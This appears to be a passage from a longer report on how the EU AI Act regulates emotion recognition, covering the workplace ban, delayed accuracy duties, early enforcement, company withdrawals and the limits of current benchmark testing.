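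The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. Software that detects a smile isn't doing emotion recognition, but software that concludes the person is happy is, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, takes the same position in its one-page guide *Forbudt brug af AI*, under which employers may record movements and facial expressions but may not use AI to infer joy, grief or embarrassment from them.

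Classifiers that output "happiness" are harder to classify legally, because their developers can say that the word describes only a facial expression. This defence is difficult under the Act because a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's advertising and sales material as well as the technical documents. A company that calls its labels observable behaviour in the manual but markets them as a guide to mood is probably selling emotion recognition. An open-source licence doesn't help either, since the exemption for open-source software does not cover banned or high-risk systems.

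The Danish agency does not count physical states such as tiredness and pain as emotions. But *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes software that monitors students' attention among its examples of banned practices, and attention is no more obviously an emotion than tiredness is.

### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers recruitment and probation, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, so it also protects job applicants whose neutral expression looks like a frown.

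Lawmakers had two kinds of reason for the ban. The Act's preamble cites the systems' limited reliability and poor generalisation, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* puts more weight on the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for workers and students to refuse. It also points out that the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions.

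The Commission's guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify, and "safety" covers protecting life and health but not protecting stock from theft. A haulage company may therefore use a camera that warns a drowsy driver. The company would need a medical or safety reason to score the driver's anger as well, and wanting drivers to be more polite would not be enough.

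Customers have less protection than staff. A call centre may analyse a caller's voice for emotion but not its own agent's, and UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* points out that the same software often analyses both. A shop camera that films customers and cashiers together raises the same problem. The ban also covers use, whatever the software was built for, so on a plain reading a manager who asks a chatbot whether an employee in a photo is angry is breaking it.

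### From notice to proof of accuracy

Outside work and education, the first duty of anyone who reads people's expressions, such as a shop reading its customers', is to tell them. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not delay it.

The duties for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, were due to apply on the same day in August 2026, and some trade articles, including UC Today's, still give that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields this covers. Shops will therefore have to announce the software for sixteen months before its provider has to document how well it works. The European Parliament (2026) reports that it approved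 the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to allow time for the necessary standards.

For AI built into regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, but the Act leaves the safety components of cars mostly to vehicle law. A feature that judges a driver's mood to choose music is hardly a safety component, so the 2027 date probably applies to it. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. A vendor that starts selling in 2027 and doesn't change its product may therefore never have to produce the evidence.

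### What a provider will have to show

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, with results for particular groups where appropriate.

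The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the provider chooses the measure. The seller of AFFDEX 1.0, for example, could truthfully report either its 94% on happy videos or its 34% overall. A provider could also count agreement with raters as accuracy.

There appears to be no technical standard for measuring the accuracy of emotion recognition. ISO's standards for testing biometric systems cover recognising people, and the European standards bodies have been writing general accuracy rules for all high-risk AI. The Act requires the Commission to work with measurement institutes to encourage benchmarks, but it does not oblige anyone to create one for emotion recognition.

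For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance. But a provider of a biometric system, including one for emotion recognition, must go to a notified body unless it has fully applied official European standards. A notified body is an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. It examines the documents, can inspect the test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It doesn't need its own collection of faces that the provider has never seen, and it doesn't have to test every product the same way. Once official standards exist, a provider that fully applies them can choose to certify itself, so a weak standard could leave buyers less informed than having no standard.

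The 2026 amendments now allow providers to process data on, for example, people's ethnic origin to find and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. Providers must delete the data afterwards and may not give anyone else access, so an outside tester that wanted to compare groups would have to recruit its own volunteers.

### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have fined anyone under the ban on emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no enforcement of any part of the Act when it introduced its series on the bans.

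The closest case since then concerns text. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) describes the warning that Italy's data protection authority gave in May 2026 to Myndoor, a start-up whose plug-in analysed employees' messages in Slack and Microsoft Teams for signs of stress. Employees chose whether to switch it on, and an employer could see a weekly summary once at least ten had done so. The authority feared that some employers would work out who was stressed. It imposed no fine, because only one company had received a summary and that company could not identify anyone.

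The Italian authority relied mainly on data protection and employment law, but it also cited the AI Act's workplace ban. The citation is surprising because CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists software that infers emotions from written text as outside the ban. But the article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, which appear only in the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems, so there is some support for both including and excluding text.

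Denmark finished its first inspections for banned AI practices in telemarketing and other sectors in September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* still listed no contact point for Austria, Belgium or Bulgaria.

### Earlier withdrawals, and rules outside the EU

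Some companies stopped reading emotions or faces before any law required it. HireVue, an American company that scores recorded job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. A privacy group had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said that software had become so much better at analysing what applicants said that their faces added little to its predictions. A buyer of any such product would want to know how much faces add, but HireVue's finding came from internal research that outsiders could not check.

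Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to new customers of its face service in June 2022 and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people, and privacy. The decision covered one product, and anyone can now ask a chatbot to infer emotions from a face instead.

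European regulators were already applying data protection law to emotion-reading software. Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints in 2022 for using software that looked for emotions in recorded customer calls. In October 2022 Stephen Bonner, deputy commissioner at the UK Information Commissioner's Office, said the office had not yet seen any emotion-reading technology that met data protection requirements. Britain has not followed the EU with a ban, so British employers must justify such systems under general data protection and equality law.

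Since 2020, Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. Since January 2026, the state's human rights law has also barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Chinese draft rules from December 2025 would instead require companies offering chatbots that imitate a human personality to assess users' emotions and step in when they find extreme ones. Neither the Illinois laws nor the Chinese draft sets an accuracy standard for reading emotions.

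### Who tests now

No public body appears to test expression-reading or emotion-reading software on data withheld from its developers. NIST comes closest, with its measurements of open mouths and eyes. Researchers sometimes test commercial programs, as Dupré and colleagues did with eight, but these are one-time studies that usually use datasets other laboratories, and sometimes vendors, can also obtain.

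Research challenges are the nearest thing to a regular test. The best known is ABAW (Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild), which academics have organised since 2020 and which includes the summed-score track described earlier. Most tracks use Aff-Wild2, a collection of several hundred videos from the web. The organisers give each team labelled training videos and unlabelled test videos. Each team runs its own software on the test videos and submits its predictions, which the organisers score.

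| | NIST's face-recognition tests | ABAW | Provider's own test under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the software | NIST | each team | the provider |
| Who has the test images | NIST | every team | the provider |
| Who has the right answers | NIST | the organisers | the provider |
| Who sets the threshold | NIST | each team | the provider |
| Results by demographic group | NIST publishes them | not part of the ranking | the provider states them where appropriate |

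ABAW's organisers keep people in the test videos out of the training videos, and they withhold the test labels so that teams can't train on the answers. But teams have the test videos, so they can watch them, adjust their software to the lighting and faces, and process each video as many times as they like, which a car could not do with a live passenger. They may also use models that other people have trained on web data, which could include the test videos because those came from the web.

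Teams can usually enter several versions, and only the best one counts. Suppose a team submits five equally good versions whose scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best score will on average be about 0.012 above their true level. This gain is small but larger than the gaps between the best methods in Hinduja and colleagues' list.

An older series, FERA, tested systems on action units in 2011, 2015 and 2017. In 2017, the organisers used 3D recordings to show each moment from nine angles, which serves the same purpose as filming a volunteer with several cameras at once.

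ABAW suits its purpose of helping researchers compare methods. Buyers cannot use it to learn how often a product on sale will raise a false alarm, because products rarely enter and it does not rank methods at a fixed false-alarm rate. The AI Act would not prevent an outside body from running a test that measures this. The Act exempts research and laboratory testing done before a product goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions.

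### Whether anyone should test

Some critics want governments to ban emotion recognition rather than test it. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, called for a ban on its use in important decisions about people's lives. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities jointly called its use highly undesirable and asked for a ban, except for health and research.

From that position, even a well-run official test looks harmful. It would shift attention from whether companies should judge people's feelings from their faces to which company does it best. Vendors would advertise their rankings, as face-recognition companies do with NIST's, and few customers would read the warning that a ranking is not an approval. Developers would also tune their software to the test, improving a practice that the critics want to end.

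European law requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year, and unreliability is one of the stated reasons for banning emotion recognition at work. A good result in an official test would therefore give vendors an argument for lifting the ban. That argument would be incomplete, because accuracy doesn't fix the imbalance of power between employer and employee. A more accurate system might even worsen it, since employees could no longer hide their irritation.

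The main argument for an outside test is that companies already sell these systems without one. Call centres can buy emotion analysis, Smart Eye offers expression analysis to carmakers, and from December 2027 providers in Europe will publish accuracy figures measured by methods they choose themselves. Without an outside test, a buyer can compare those figures only by trusting the sellers. Outside tests also give critics evidence. NIST's 2019 study measured the differences in false matches between demographic groups, and opponents of face recognition have quoted its figures ever since.

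Both sides have a point, and much depends on what the tester uses as the right answer. If a public body scored emotion labels against raters' opinions, it would give vendors the endorsement that critics fear without any evidence about feelings. Testing action units against trained coders carries less of that risk. It would give animators and psychologists the information they need, and the tester could publicly contradict any vendor that advertised the result as proof of mood reading.
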